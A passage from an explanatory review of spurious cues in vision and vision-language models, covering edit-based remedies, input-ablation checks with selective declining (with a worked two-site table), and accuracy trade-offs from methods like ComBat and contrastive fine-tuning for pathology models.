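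Alavi replaces labels with edits that change the suspected cue and leave the answer alone. Accuracy on the worst combination in the bird photographs reached 98.2% with exact edits but 78.9% with edits from an image generator, mainly because the generator often failed to change the background. When the edits covered only the background and 5% of them secretly swapped the bird as well, accuracy on the worst combination fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) instead uses a vision-language model to apply experts' general advice, for example about bandages in skin photographs, so that experts don't have to label every image.

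### Comparing answers at use

A user who can't retrain a model can run it with and without an input and compare the answers. If the input is the evidence the answer should depend on, such as the image, an unchanged answer suggests that the model may not be using it, and the system could decline to answer. This rule would reject many correct answers, because text and image often support the same answer. GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% on HumanVQA with the image and 54.3% without it, so it was right both times on at least 42.7% of the questions. Declining whenever the answer stayed the same would therefore discard at least 48% of its correct answers. Comparing the model's probabilities instead would discard fewer, since an image can properly raise a model's confidence without changing its answer.

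If the input is the suspected cue, a changed answer is the warning. Chiu and colleagues' procedure for false metadata works this way. In the two-site example, suppose the system declines whenever hiding the scanner changes the answer:

| Link between site and disease | Patients who get an answer | Accuracy on those patients | Accuracy without declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 74% | 97% | 90% |
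| None | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Reversed | 26% | 31% | 10% |

The rule helps in every row, but the model still does badly once the link reverses, because the patients who get an answer are mostly those for whom scanner and sign are both wrong. The share of patients without an answer is also useful, because a rise from 26% to 74% at a new hospital shows that something has changed, even if nobody knows the diagnoses.

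### When the cue carries real signal

Any remedy that works loses the accuracy the cue added on data where it still predicts the label. In one of Alavi's tests, a network had to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four planted cues. With ordinary training, it reached 99.2% accuracy on similar pictures but 0% on the worst combination of cues. Removing all four cues raised the worst case to 70.9%, but the network could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone.

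Those cues were artificial, so nothing of medical value was lost. With real hospital images, a correction aimed at the scanner may also remove differences between the patients. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* tested ComBat, a standard method that adjusts each centre's features to a common average and spread while trying to preserve biological differences. A score combining accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 set-ups, with an average drop of 0.63 points across all 48. The researchers suggest the method may discard information needed for diagnosis.

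Training can work better than such a generic adjustment. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) evaluates ten models with a robustness index, which is high if slides with similar features share a tissue or cancer type rather than a medical centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* raised this index for every model it tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. On one of the collections, slides of the same class also became slightly less tightly grouped for every model. This drawback is minor if a model will be used on slides from new laboratories, but a laboratory that only analyses its own slides may have no reason to accept it.
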